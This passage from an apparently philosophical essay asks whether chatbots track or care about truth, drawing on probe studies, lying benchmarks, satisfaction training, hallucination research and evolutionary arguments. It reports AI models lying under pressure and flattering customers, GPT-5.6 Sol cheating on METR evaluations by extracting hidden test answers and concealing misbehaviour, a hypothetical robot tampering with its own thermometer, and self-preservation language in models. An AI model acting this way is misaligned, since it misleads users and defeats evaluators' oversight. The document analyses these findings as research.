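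Indifference to truth may not be enough to make a system a bullshitter, though. A thermometer is also indifferent to truth, and nobody accuses it of bullshit. We blame a salesman for it because he could have cared about the truth. Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who made a similar accusation against AI in 2023, thought that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so they based their accusation on the designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues disagree. They think that the outcomes a system prioritizes and the way it represents the world internally are enough to make it a bullshitter in Frankfurt's full sense.

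Another reply is that chatbots differ. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that rewarding truthful answers can make truth the purpose of a model's internal states, then Hicks, Humphries and Slater could be right about some chatbots and wrong about others. Researchers would have to examine each model to find out which. They might find that a model tracks the truth without finding that it cares about the truth. Caring, in the functional sense, means having a state that makes the model seek contrary evidence, give things up for accuracy, resist mere pressure and withdraw its errors.

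### Looking for truth inside a model

To lie, a model would need some internal record of what is true that its words could contradict. Researchers look for one with probes. When a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, **x**. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the sentence from this list. To build one kind, researchers average the lists for many true sentences, average the lists for many false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If θ is the difference, the probe's estimate that a new sentence is true is

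*p*(**x**) = σ(θ · **x**)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Such probes often give the right answer, but it is hard to know what they detect. People believe most of the simple truths that researchers use as examples, so a probe may have learned to detect what people commonly believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) also reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that two early kinds of probe failed on negated versions of the sentences.

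Schouten and colleagues tested how probes respond to context, using four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one example, the prompt contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by statements that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and then the answer "June". The statements contradict the answer, so they should lower the probe's estimate of the probability that it is correct. Such statements generally moved the estimate in the right direction. For one probe of the smaller Llama 2 model, the average estimate was 0.50 when an answer stood alone, 0.78 when the statements supported it, and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

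But when the researchers replaced the statements with random characters, the estimate changed by about as much, on average, as it had with the real ones. Unrelated statements had nearly as large an effect. A probe trained with supporting statements did better, though gibberish still moved its estimate about half as much as real statements did.

The researchers also altered the larger Llama 2 model's internal numbers so that the probe would rate a supporting statement as less true. The estimate for the answer it supported then fell by at most about ten percentage points, so what the probe detects seems to partly affect how the model draws conclusions. This is evidence that a few small, old models track truth internally, although random letters can disturb the tracking. It isn't evidence that they care about truth, just as a fuel gauge's accuracy isn't evidence that the driver heeds it.

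Internal states may also look like a record of the truth when they only indicate what the model is about to say. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, simple problems such as whether four numbers add up to an even number. The model wrote a few lines before its verdict. At each step, the researchers used the model's own probabilities for the two possible verdicts to calculate

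δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

The model counted as settled once it gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 88% relative to the alternative and never switched afterwards. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. On the even-number problems the model was always right, so δ would have looked like a perfect truth detector. When the model had to say which of two sums was larger, it was right only 84% of the time, and δ still matched the answers it went on to give, including eight wrong ones. This result is a good reason to test a supposed truth detector on questions that the model gets wrong, but it is not evidence about whether the model tracks truth or is concerned with it.

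### Saying what one believes

A model that knows more will say fewer false things, even if it is no more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy. For each fact, one prompt pressures the model to say something false. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief. The model is accurate if this belief is true, and it has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief.

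*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts ask the model to make up statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. Others give it a reason to deny well-known facts, or give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The rest test whether it will repeat a falsehood it has already told.

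Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten leading models, ranging from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current rates may be quite different.

In Frankfurt's terms, the models look more like liars than bullshitters, since they often give the right answer when the prompt doesn't push them away from it. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases, which counts in favour of truth-tracking.

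The benchmark is harder to interpret as a test of concern. The functional definition requires a system to give up other things for accuracy, and these models often did the reverse, saying false things to comply with the prompt. But honesty differs from concern for truth. An embezzler who keeps false accounts for the auditor needs true ones for himself, and may take great care to keep them accurate. The models may also have been following instructions. When the researchers added an instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty scores of two older Llama models rose by 12.2% and 8.8%. If one sentence can make that much difference, a model's honesty depends at least partly on its instructions.

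### Giving way to a mistaken user

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may not be lying, because the user may have changed its mind. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence. They cite Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that language models change their answers to appeal to different audiences. Even when a change of answer looks like flattery, it doesn't show on its own whether the model still holds its original view.

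Schouten and colleagues found a possible sign of credulity. They compared OLMo, an openly available language model, with a version that had gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned version's later layers responded more strongly to whether a statement was labelled correct or incorrect in the text. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. If chatbots treat users' statements in the same way, some of their agreement with users may be sincere.

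A good test of deference would check what the model believes after it gives in to a user. Suppose it says that water boils at about 90°C in the mountain hut, the user insists that it is 100°C, and the model agrees. A researcher could then ask again without insisting. If the model returns to 90°C, it was humouring the user, and if it still says 100°C, the user's insistence seems to have persuaded it. Either way it would fail the functional definition, since the user gave no reason. The test should also include a user who gives a good reason, such as that the kettle is really a pressure cooker. A model that refused to change its answer then would fail too.

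### Training for approval

Liang and colleagues studied the effect of rewarding a model for pleasing people. They compared two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with versions trained for user satisfaction. Each model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled the information the model had about whether the cheapest product included that feature. The table gives the percentage of replies from the larger model, Llama 3 8B, stating that the cheapest product had the feature.

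| What the model knew | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model usually answered yes even when it had information that the answer was no. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between its information and its answers fell from 0.575 to 0.269. More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the highest satisfaction rating.

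To measure indifference, the researchers compared the model's statements with its beliefs, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the proportion of statements it claims are true.

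Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to four statements about a phone, so that σ is about 0.32. If it tells a customer that only the first two are true, *r* is about 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it says that only the last two are true, *r* is about −0.95 and the index is still 0.05, because a consistent liar's statements depend on his beliefs as much as an honest person's do. If it says that only the first and last are true, μ₁ and μ₀ are both 0.5 and the index is 1, because its beliefs make no difference to what it says.

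Training for satisfaction raised the index by 0.285, but the models' beliefs did not become much less accurate. Liang and colleagues say that a trained model was more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

These results count against both truth-tracking and concern. The model's statements to customers became less reliable, and it gave up accuracy to please them. But the study covers only two small models and a reward for immediate satisfaction, and developers who also reward correct answers may get different results. A low index would not show that a model cared about truth, either. A program that prints whatever it has in memory would score close to 0, and so would a thermometer if we treated the height of its mercury as a belief.

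The training also increased "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. The estimated harm to customers from each case of paltering nearly doubled. Liang and colleagues classify paltering as bullshit, but it seems closer to lying, since anyone who does it on purpose has to keep track of which statements are true. The evidence that paltering became more common is weaker than the figures in the table, because another language model decided which replies were misleading, and when people judged such replies, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

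### Guessing and grading

Many of a chatbot's falsehoods are guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such guesses to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate text, but no pattern in the text would let it work out a birthday it has hardly ever seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They prove a more general result by treating any model as a judge of whether statements are valid. Roughly, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice the error rate it would have as a judge.

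Developers could then train the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". So a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains.

Their remedy is to announce a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

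*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score for answering is then −1 point at 80% confidence and half a point at 95% confidence.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer itself. Following Heidegger, they argue that time, mood and care stabilise human understanding, while a transformer only relates words to other words. They say it must always continue the text and cannot suspend judgement or abstain. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950. In another, given a prompt in which a flashlight was in a drawer and the batteries were on a shelf, GPT-4 wrote that the flashlight was on the shelf.

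But a transformer can produce another token without making a claim, because it can write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always gave this answer would make no errors. Their explanation also doesn't depend on the model being a transformer, or even on its predicting the next word. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that learned caution only hides the fault, but one remedy they want researchers to explore is training that rewards a model for withholding an answer, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues propose.

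Their account does predict that errors should cluster in tasks that depend on things like time, mood or the practical use of objects. They illustrate this with one GPT-4 reply for each of seven categories, but they don't test it, because they make no comparison with other kinds of task. They also gave twelve models a statement about being shut down, and ten used more language of self-preservation when a fictional history came first. This suggests that a model's talk of caring is weak evidence that it cares, though it doesn't bear on whether models track truth or are concerned for it.

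### What developers aim for

At least one developer, OpenAI, says it wants models to admit ignorance. According to its *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says it is better to indicate uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI tests this with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. According to its *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model can decline to answer, and an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible while getting as few as possible wrong.

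On these questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, answered correctly 24% of the time and answered wrongly 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, with 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model gave slightly more right answers overall, but when the newer model answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4.

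This is an improvement in truth-tracking, since a user can rely more on what the newer model says. But we can't tell how much of it is due to OpenAI's stated aim, because the two models probably differ in many other ways. OpenAI had earlier found that o1-mini and o1-preview, which were designed to think for longer, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and its smaller version, and suggested that they might be using the extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. However, o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it hardly ever declined, so extra reasoning isn't enough to make a model decline.

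The figures are also weak evidence about concern for truth. A student who leaves questions blank because wrong answers lose marks may have no interest in the subject. Guessing doesn't always show indifference either, since someone who loves facts may guess in a pub quiz, where everyone knows that people are guessing. The birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are stronger evidence, because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

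### Satisfying the scorer

A system that learns from scores may also find ways to score well without doing the task. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that was designed to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

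| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Together, though, they show how much satisfying a scorer can differ from doing the task.

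When a model cheats by copying the expected answer, the cheating counts against concern for truth. The model seems to pursue accuracy only for the score, as the kettle manufacturer pursued it for his customers, and the functional definition requires the conduct to continue when accuracy no longer benefits the system. The cheating isn't a failure of truth-tracking, because the copied answer is correct. The model also isn't indifferent to the facts about the test, since it has to attend closely to them.

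Some of the cheating may reflect unclear rules, since METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR also reports concealment of misbehaviour, which is harder to explain this way. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

METR also found that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment, which is a problem for behavioural tests of concern. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A model that met the functional definition in a laboratory might likewise have learned what researchers reward. Researchers would need to observe it being careful when nothing suggested that anyone would check.

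### People and the same tests

Hauser's rule requires a test of concern for truth to apply equally to people, who often bluff too. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and invent plausible answers on written ones. They add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where anyone who made up birthdays would soon be embarrassed. Haugeland would say that only someone with a self that matters to them can be embarrassed. But on Kalai and colleagues' account, embarrassment helps because it penalises confident mistakes, and a scoring rule can penalise them without causing embarrassment.

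Ren and colleagues gave their pressure prompts only to models, so it is hard to compare how often people and models lie. A press officer whose employer wants her to deny a fault in a product may lie more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. We would need to give people the same prompts and a similar reason to comply before concluding that the models were unusually dishonest.

People also tend to accept conclusions they want to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Suppose a man has just bought an expensive car. He reads all the good reviews and finds fault with the bad ones, and soon he sincerely believes that he made an excellent choice. MASK wouldn't count him as a liar, and his Bullshit Index would be low, because what he says matches what he believes. But he fails the functional definition, at least about cars, because he avoids evidence against his view.

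Qwen3-4B did something that looks similar when it kept writing after its answer had settled. But the car buyer wants a particular answer, and nothing suggests that Qwen3-4B wanted the sum to be even. Zhang and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that its written reasoning was unfaithful.

A man who fools himself about the car he has bought may still care about truth. If he smells gas in his kitchen, he will look for the leak, even if he would much rather believe that there isn't one. We excuse some of people's failures because they show concern elsewhere, and we could do the same for a model that cheated on software tests but was careful about medical doses when carelessness would have earned a better score. Having something to lose can also make a person less accurate. The man fools himself because he has money and pride invested in his choice, and a chatbot with nothing invested in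 it might read the car's reviews more fairly.

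## What kind of stake concern for truth would need

The car buyer's stake in his choice makes him a worse judge of the reviews. This is a problem for the argument that computers don't understand what they say because they have no stake in anything, unless it specifies the right kind of stake. The argument's defenders have suggested survival, a sense of who one is, and one's standing with other speakers.

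### A rustle in the grass

Survival looks like the strongest candidate, since an animal that gets its surroundings badly wrong may die. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and 5% of such rustles come from a predator. Running away does the animal 1 unit of harm, while staying when there is a predator does 100, because the predator catches it. The expected harm from staying is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the animal does better to run, although 95 times out of 100 there is no predator.

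Running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, so in this situation the animal doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 50% to survive. It does have some reason to find out whether there is a predator this time. If it could always tell, it would run only when it had to, and would lose an average of 0.05 per rustle instead of 1. Even a perfect ear is therefore not worth having if it uses up more than the 0.95 per rustle it saves. The animal also couldn't spend four weeks on the question, as De Luc did on the boiling point of water, because it would starve.

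We can learn from the example what the animal should do, but much less about what it believes. It may believe each time that there is a predator, which is usually false, or only that there might be one, which is true. Or it may just jump, without believing anything. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) make the same point about people who look before crossing a road that is almost certainly empty. They needn't think that a car is coming, and if they had to bet their lives either way, they might well bet that none was. An evolved policy of the form "when in doubt, do *x*" can often be enough, without a false belief.

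We could try to tell these possibilities apart by changing how much the animal loses by running. Suppose it would have to abandon food it has found, so that running now means a loss of 10 instead of 1. An animal that was sure there was a predator would still run, because 10 is less than 100. An animal that put the chance at 5% would stay, because 10 is more than 5. Both would have run when the loss was only 1. A false belief can therefore do as well as a true one when it guides a single kind of decision, but it causes trouble when the animal has to use it for others.

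### Whether selection favours true beliefs

Some philosophers have used cases like this one to argue that evolution will favour false beliefs whenever one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Chris Stephens, in a 2001 paper, called this the better-safe-than-sorry argument and asked when true beliefs are selectively advantageous, which seems a better question than whether they are. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, which helps it survive.

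McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution had, in effect, designed people to have. They rejected most candidates, either because a cautious policy would explain the behaviour just as well or because the false belief was only a by-product of a useful bias. Similarly, it makes sense to buy a smoke detector that goes off too readily, but its false alarms are not useful in themselves, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better.

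The only candidates they accepted were positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or the people one loves. Some of their best evidence comes from a study of gay men in the late 1980s who had been living with AIDS for about a year. Men who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who didn't, even after the researchers allowed for age, self-reported health and number of symptoms. Perhaps denial protected the others from stress. The men may also have sensed things about their condition that the researchers didn't measure, in which case the more hopeful men had better reasons for hope than the researchers knew.

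Other writers dispute this conclusion from both sides. Millikan (2010) questions whether even positive illusions are evolved false beliefs. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also find the case for positive illusions weak, but think that successful systems of belief rely heavily on other kinds of falsehood. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, argue that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that take none. If so, we should expect some false beliefs even where falsehood brings no advantage.

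The psychologist Donald Hoffman goes much further, and thinks evolution has given us perceptions that work like the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide what is going on inside the machine. Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* reconstructs Hoffman's model with bananas that range from green through yellow to black, with yellow the most nutritious. An animal has four signals to cover the whole range and always picks the banana that gets the highest-ranked signal. If the signals have to keep the colours in order, the top signal must cover the best yellow bananas and everything darker, so the animal sometimes picks a rotten one. The best such arrangement scores an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. An arrangement that groups slightly green bananas with slightly overripe ones scores 0.67, although its signals no longer show which banana is darker.

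The accurate animal does badly partly because it must always take the top signal. If it could learn to prefer the second or third, it could see the colours in order and still avoid the black bananas. A commentary from the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, similarly argues that it is better for an animal to see that 100 gallons of water is more than 50 and learn to choose 50 when appropriate than to see 50 as the larger amount.

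Hoffman and his colleagues also prove, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), that a strategy of maximising expected fitness does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) explains that the "truth-first" animal in the proof builds its picture of the world by maximum likelihood, and that its "fitness-first" rival always drives it to extinction.

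The rustle shows why. A truth-first animal that settles on the most likely state concludes that there is no predator, stays, and loses 5 units on average. Its rival weighs both possibilities and runs, losing 1. But the first animal does worse because it ignored the 5% chance of a predator. An animal that correctly believed in that chance would run too. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* raises the further question of whether an animal needs truth to work out its fitness. Either the animal or the selection that shaped it has to be sensitive to how often rustles come from predators.

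A related objection is that perceptions in these models do represent something accurately, namely fitness payoffs. Hoffman's side replied, in a response published by Leiter Reports, that payoffs aren't objective features of the world, because they cease to exist if the organism does. This seems to mean only that payoffs are facts about a relation. A fox is dangerous to a rabbit, and this is true even though it would stop being true if there were no rabbits.

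The most convincing criticism is that an animal has many things to do. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. When choosing where to lay its eggs, the frog could see very fresh and very salty pools as alike, since both are bad. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

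Berke and colleagues simulated this with populations of 1,000 agents choosing among eleven resources, numbered in order. Each agent saw every resource as either red or green. They counted an agent's vision as veridical if the colours divided the order in one place, with 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green, for example. An agent saw the resources in the same colours for every task, but it could choose red for one task and green for another. Agents that chose well had more offspring, which inherited their colours with a few random changes. After 1,500 generations, the most common kind of vision was non-veridical in 92% of the simulations with a single task and veridical in 97% of those with 2,000 possible tasks.

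This is a very modest sort of truth, and the result depends on perception staying fixed when goals change. Martínez reaches a similar conclusion differently, arguing that Hoffman's result holds only when a single cue determines what the animal does. When the animal must combine information from several sources, visual information alone doesn't determine which action is best, so the animal does better if vision represents how things are and a later stage makes the decision.

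Neither result means that selection favours knowing as much as possible. *Between Interface and Truth* proves that, with many tasks and one fixed way of representing the world, selection preserves exactly the distinctions the tasks require. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that we can apply to the rustle. Suppose the noise may be a predator or harmless, and on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely. An animal that can tell only whether the noise is a predator has one bit of information and always knows whether to run. A second animal always knows which side the noise is on, but can tell whether it is a predator only when it is on the right. This animal has more information, 1.5 bits on average, but chooses correctly only 75% of the time.

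Survival therefore gives a creature a stake in many truths, and probably in more of them the more varied its life is. The need to survive may even explain curiosity, because people can't foresee which facts they will need. But selection can produce accuracy without any concern for it, as in Berke and colleagues' simulations. Each simulated agent is little more than a string of eleven colours, and presumably doesn't care whether it is wrong.

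### Judges with an interest in the case

Courts commonly exclude judges who have something to gain from a case. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the United States Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing alcohol because the mayor who tried the case had a stake in the verdict. He received a fee only if he convicted.

The mayor had an interest in the outcome because he stood to gain from one verdict whatever the facts were. A judge can also have an interest in getting the verdict right. Such a judge wants the defendant convicted if he is guilty and acquitted if he isn't, and has no other preference. The rule against interested judges is meant to remove the first kind of interest so that the second will have more influence. Smith's description of judgment as dispassionate but committed fits a judge who has only the second kind.

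A person can have selfish reasons to be accurate. Suppose a weather forecaster's employer reduces her bonus by the square of the difference between her forecast probability of rain and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). She does best, on average, by reporting exactly what she believes. After forecasting a 90% chance of rain, she has a reason to hope for rain, but the bonus never gives her a reason to misstate the chance. But her interest in accuracy lasts only as long as the bonus does.

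A person's identity can give her an interest in a particular outcome or an interest in accuracy. Haugeland asked who a scientist would be, professionally, if her specialty died. A physicist in that position has an interest in the outcome, because she loses part of herself if her theory fails. She may also have an interest in accuracy, because she thinks of herself as someone who faces up to results that don't fit. The two interests conflict when the theory is in trouble, which is when, on Haugeland's account, she most needs to listen to the evidence. He can reply that being a scientist, properly understood, includes being ready to give up the specialty. That is a reasonable ideal, but then her concern for truth comes from her commitment to it, and having a lot to lose makes that commitment harder to keep.

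McKay and Dennett report evidence of how much this sort of investment can distort judgement. In one study, 95% of people rated their partners above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. In another, 86% of parents thought their children had more good qualities than the average child. It is unlikely that nearly all of them were right, even though few things matter more to most people than their partners and children.

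Concern for one's standing with other people can also encourage or discourage truthfulness, depending on what those people reward and what they can check. McKay and Dennett use Aesop's boy who cried wolf to show that regular liars lose credibility with listeners who remember what they were told and can compare it with the facts. A judge whose decisions go to an appeal court has a similar reason to get the law right. If she faces an election next year, she may also have a reason to give the sentences that voters like. A speaker who is punished for unpopular claims has a stake in agreeing with her audience. The shopping assistants that researchers trained for customer satisfaction learned to give pleasing answers, and having more to lose from a bad rating probably would not have made them more truthful.

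The argument for a gap needs the stake to be an interest in getting the answer right. An interest in the outcome isn't enough for concern for truth, as the mayor shows, and a judge can care about reaching the right verdict without such an interest. Defenders of the argument could say that even a disinterested judge has things in her own life that she could lose, and that she couldn't care about anything otherwise. This may be so. But her other interests seem to matter mainly because she can sacrifice them for accuracy, as when she gives up a holiday to reread the evidence. Any other goal could serve this purpose, and the functionalist's robot has one, reaching its charger, which it puts at risk to find out which thermometer is wrong.

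If the stake is instead an interest in getting things right for its own sake, the premise that concern for truth requires a stake is hard to dispute, because the two are almost the same thing. But then the premise that computers have no stake in anything amounts to the claim that they don't care about truth. A defender of the argument can't establish this by pointing out that computers don't starve, have careers to lose or get embarrassed by their mistakes, since a creature can have all of those stakes and still not care about truth.

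### Building a machine that can come to harm

Some researchers want to give machines a stake anyway. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that people usually think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They propose giving machines the goal of preserving themselves. Animals preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps conditions inside the body, such as temperature, within narrow limits.

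Man and Damasio think that feelings signal that something needs repair and motivate a creature to fix it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot would have to monitor its own internal state to perceive threats to it. Man and Damasio think that soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, could provide the raw materials for a machine with feelings, and that progress in deep learning also makes such a machine more feasible.

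Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already described how a system might learn to look after itself. Their theory starts from a set point, the level at which some condition in the body ought to be. The "drive" is a measure of how far away the body is. For a single condition, such as temperature, the formula in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* amounts to

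*D*(*h*) = |*s* − *h*|^(*n*/*m*)

Here *s* is the set point, *h* is the present level, and *n* and *m* are numbers that the modeller chooses. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(*h*ₜ) − *D*(*h*ₜ₊₁)

Suppose a robot's set point is 30°C, its circuits are at 45°C, and *n*/*m* is 2. The drive is 15², or 225. If the robot moves out of the sun and cools to 40°C, the drive falls to 10², or 100, so the reward is 125. The same five-degree drop from 35°C to 30°C would give a reward of only 25. Cooling below the set point does harm, so going from 30°C to 25°C gives a reward of −25. With several needs, the drive is the distance between two points in a space with one dimension for each need, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes.

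The robot can also accept a worse temperature now to reach a better one later. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. If the only deep shade is across a hot yard, the robot might reach 50°C on the way, for a reward of 225 − 400 = −175, and then cool to 30°C, for a reward of 400. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, the journey is worth −175 + 0.9 × 400 = 185, while staying at 45°C is worth 0. So the robot has a use for true information about where the shade is.

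Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with rewards defined in this way, seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Other researchers have used the theory to model a craving for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to feeding, using artificial agents that learn from experience. Unlike a thermostat, such an agent learns which actions will meet its needs. But the formula gives it no reward for being right about anything that doesn't affect those needs.

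The formula doesn't even guarantee that the robot will care about its own temperature. The robot calculates its reward from a thermometer reading. If it learns to hold ice against the thermometer, the reading falls to 30°C and it gets a reward of 225, while its circuits go on heating up. If the robot can really be damaged, overheating will harm it whatever the thermometer shows. This is an advantage of Man and Damasio's proposal over a reward alone, since the robot can't change the temperature at which its circuits melt. However, a robot that has melted can't learn from its mistake. Unless milder damage comes first, only its designers, or a process that selects among many robots, can make use of the failure.

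A developer could try to give a chatbot a stake in truth more directly, by supplying it with electricity only while its answers were correct. Its survival would then depend on accuracy, or at least on what the person checking the answers thought was accurate. The chatbot would be like the kettle manufacturer who corrects his figures to keep his customers. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden test answers when only a score depended on them, and the threat of being switched off would presumably give a system more reason to cheat.

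### Simulated needs and backup copies

One objection to all such proposals is that a simulated need isn't a need. A program might have a variable called "energy" that falls by 1 every second. The program searches a simulated field for food and stops when the variable reaches 0. A programmer can change the variable's value or name at any time, and it is hard to believe that doing so rescues or harms anything.

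The reply that best fits Man and Damasio's proposal is to use a physical robot instead of a simulation. The robot's torn skin and empty battery are real, even if a computer controls it. This answers the part of the objection about whether the damage is real. But a car can also have a flat battery, which is bad for the driver and not for the car, so anyone who makes the objection can still ask why a flat battery is any worse for the robot than for the car.

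A functionalist would reply that a need is whatever plays the right role in a system, so it doesn't matter whether the thing needed is sugar or a number. A bank balance is a number in a computer, and a woman whose balance falls to zero has lost something, because she already needed the food and housing that the money would have bought. The energy variable has to do more than this, since it has to help make the program something that can lose in the first place. That is more plausible if running out of energy ends a long history of learning and projects than if it stops a search that the programmer started a minute before. But the functionalist still has to explain why such a history makes the ending bad for the program.

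The other objection is that a computer can be restored from a copy. Suppose a robot drives off a cliff, and its owner loads last night's backup into a new body. Only a day's memories seem to be missing. If the owner makes a copy every minute, almost nothing is missing, so the robot may seem never to have had anything to lose.

This assumes that the restored robot is the same robot, which is questionable. A man with an identical twin can still die. A bacterium that has just divided has a nearly perfect copy beside it, but people who think only living things have a stake don't conclude that bacteria have none. They can reply that the backup, unlike a twin, has the robot's own memories and plans. That reply relies on a theory of personal identity on which memories and plans are enough for survival, and many philosophers reject such theories.

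People also choose whether a robot is copied. A developer could make a robot's memory impossible to read out, or keep no backups. It would be odd if this were enough to make the robot care about truth. Suppose two robots are investigating a faulty thermometer and are exactly alike, except that the owner of one has a backup that neither robot knows about. If one robot is concerned to find the fault, it is hard to see how the other could fail to be, although only the one without a backup would be lost for good if it were destroyed.

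Even a perfect backup protects only the system itself. If a medical chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, restoring the chatbot from that morning's backup doesn't help the patient. It may make things worse, because the restored chatbot will have no record that there is anyone to warn. A system that cared about getting doses right would have a stake here whether or not it could die, because something it cared about would have gone badly. The objection from copying therefore counts against survival as the stake, but much less against an interest in getting things right. None of this gives us reason to think that any chatbot has such an interest.
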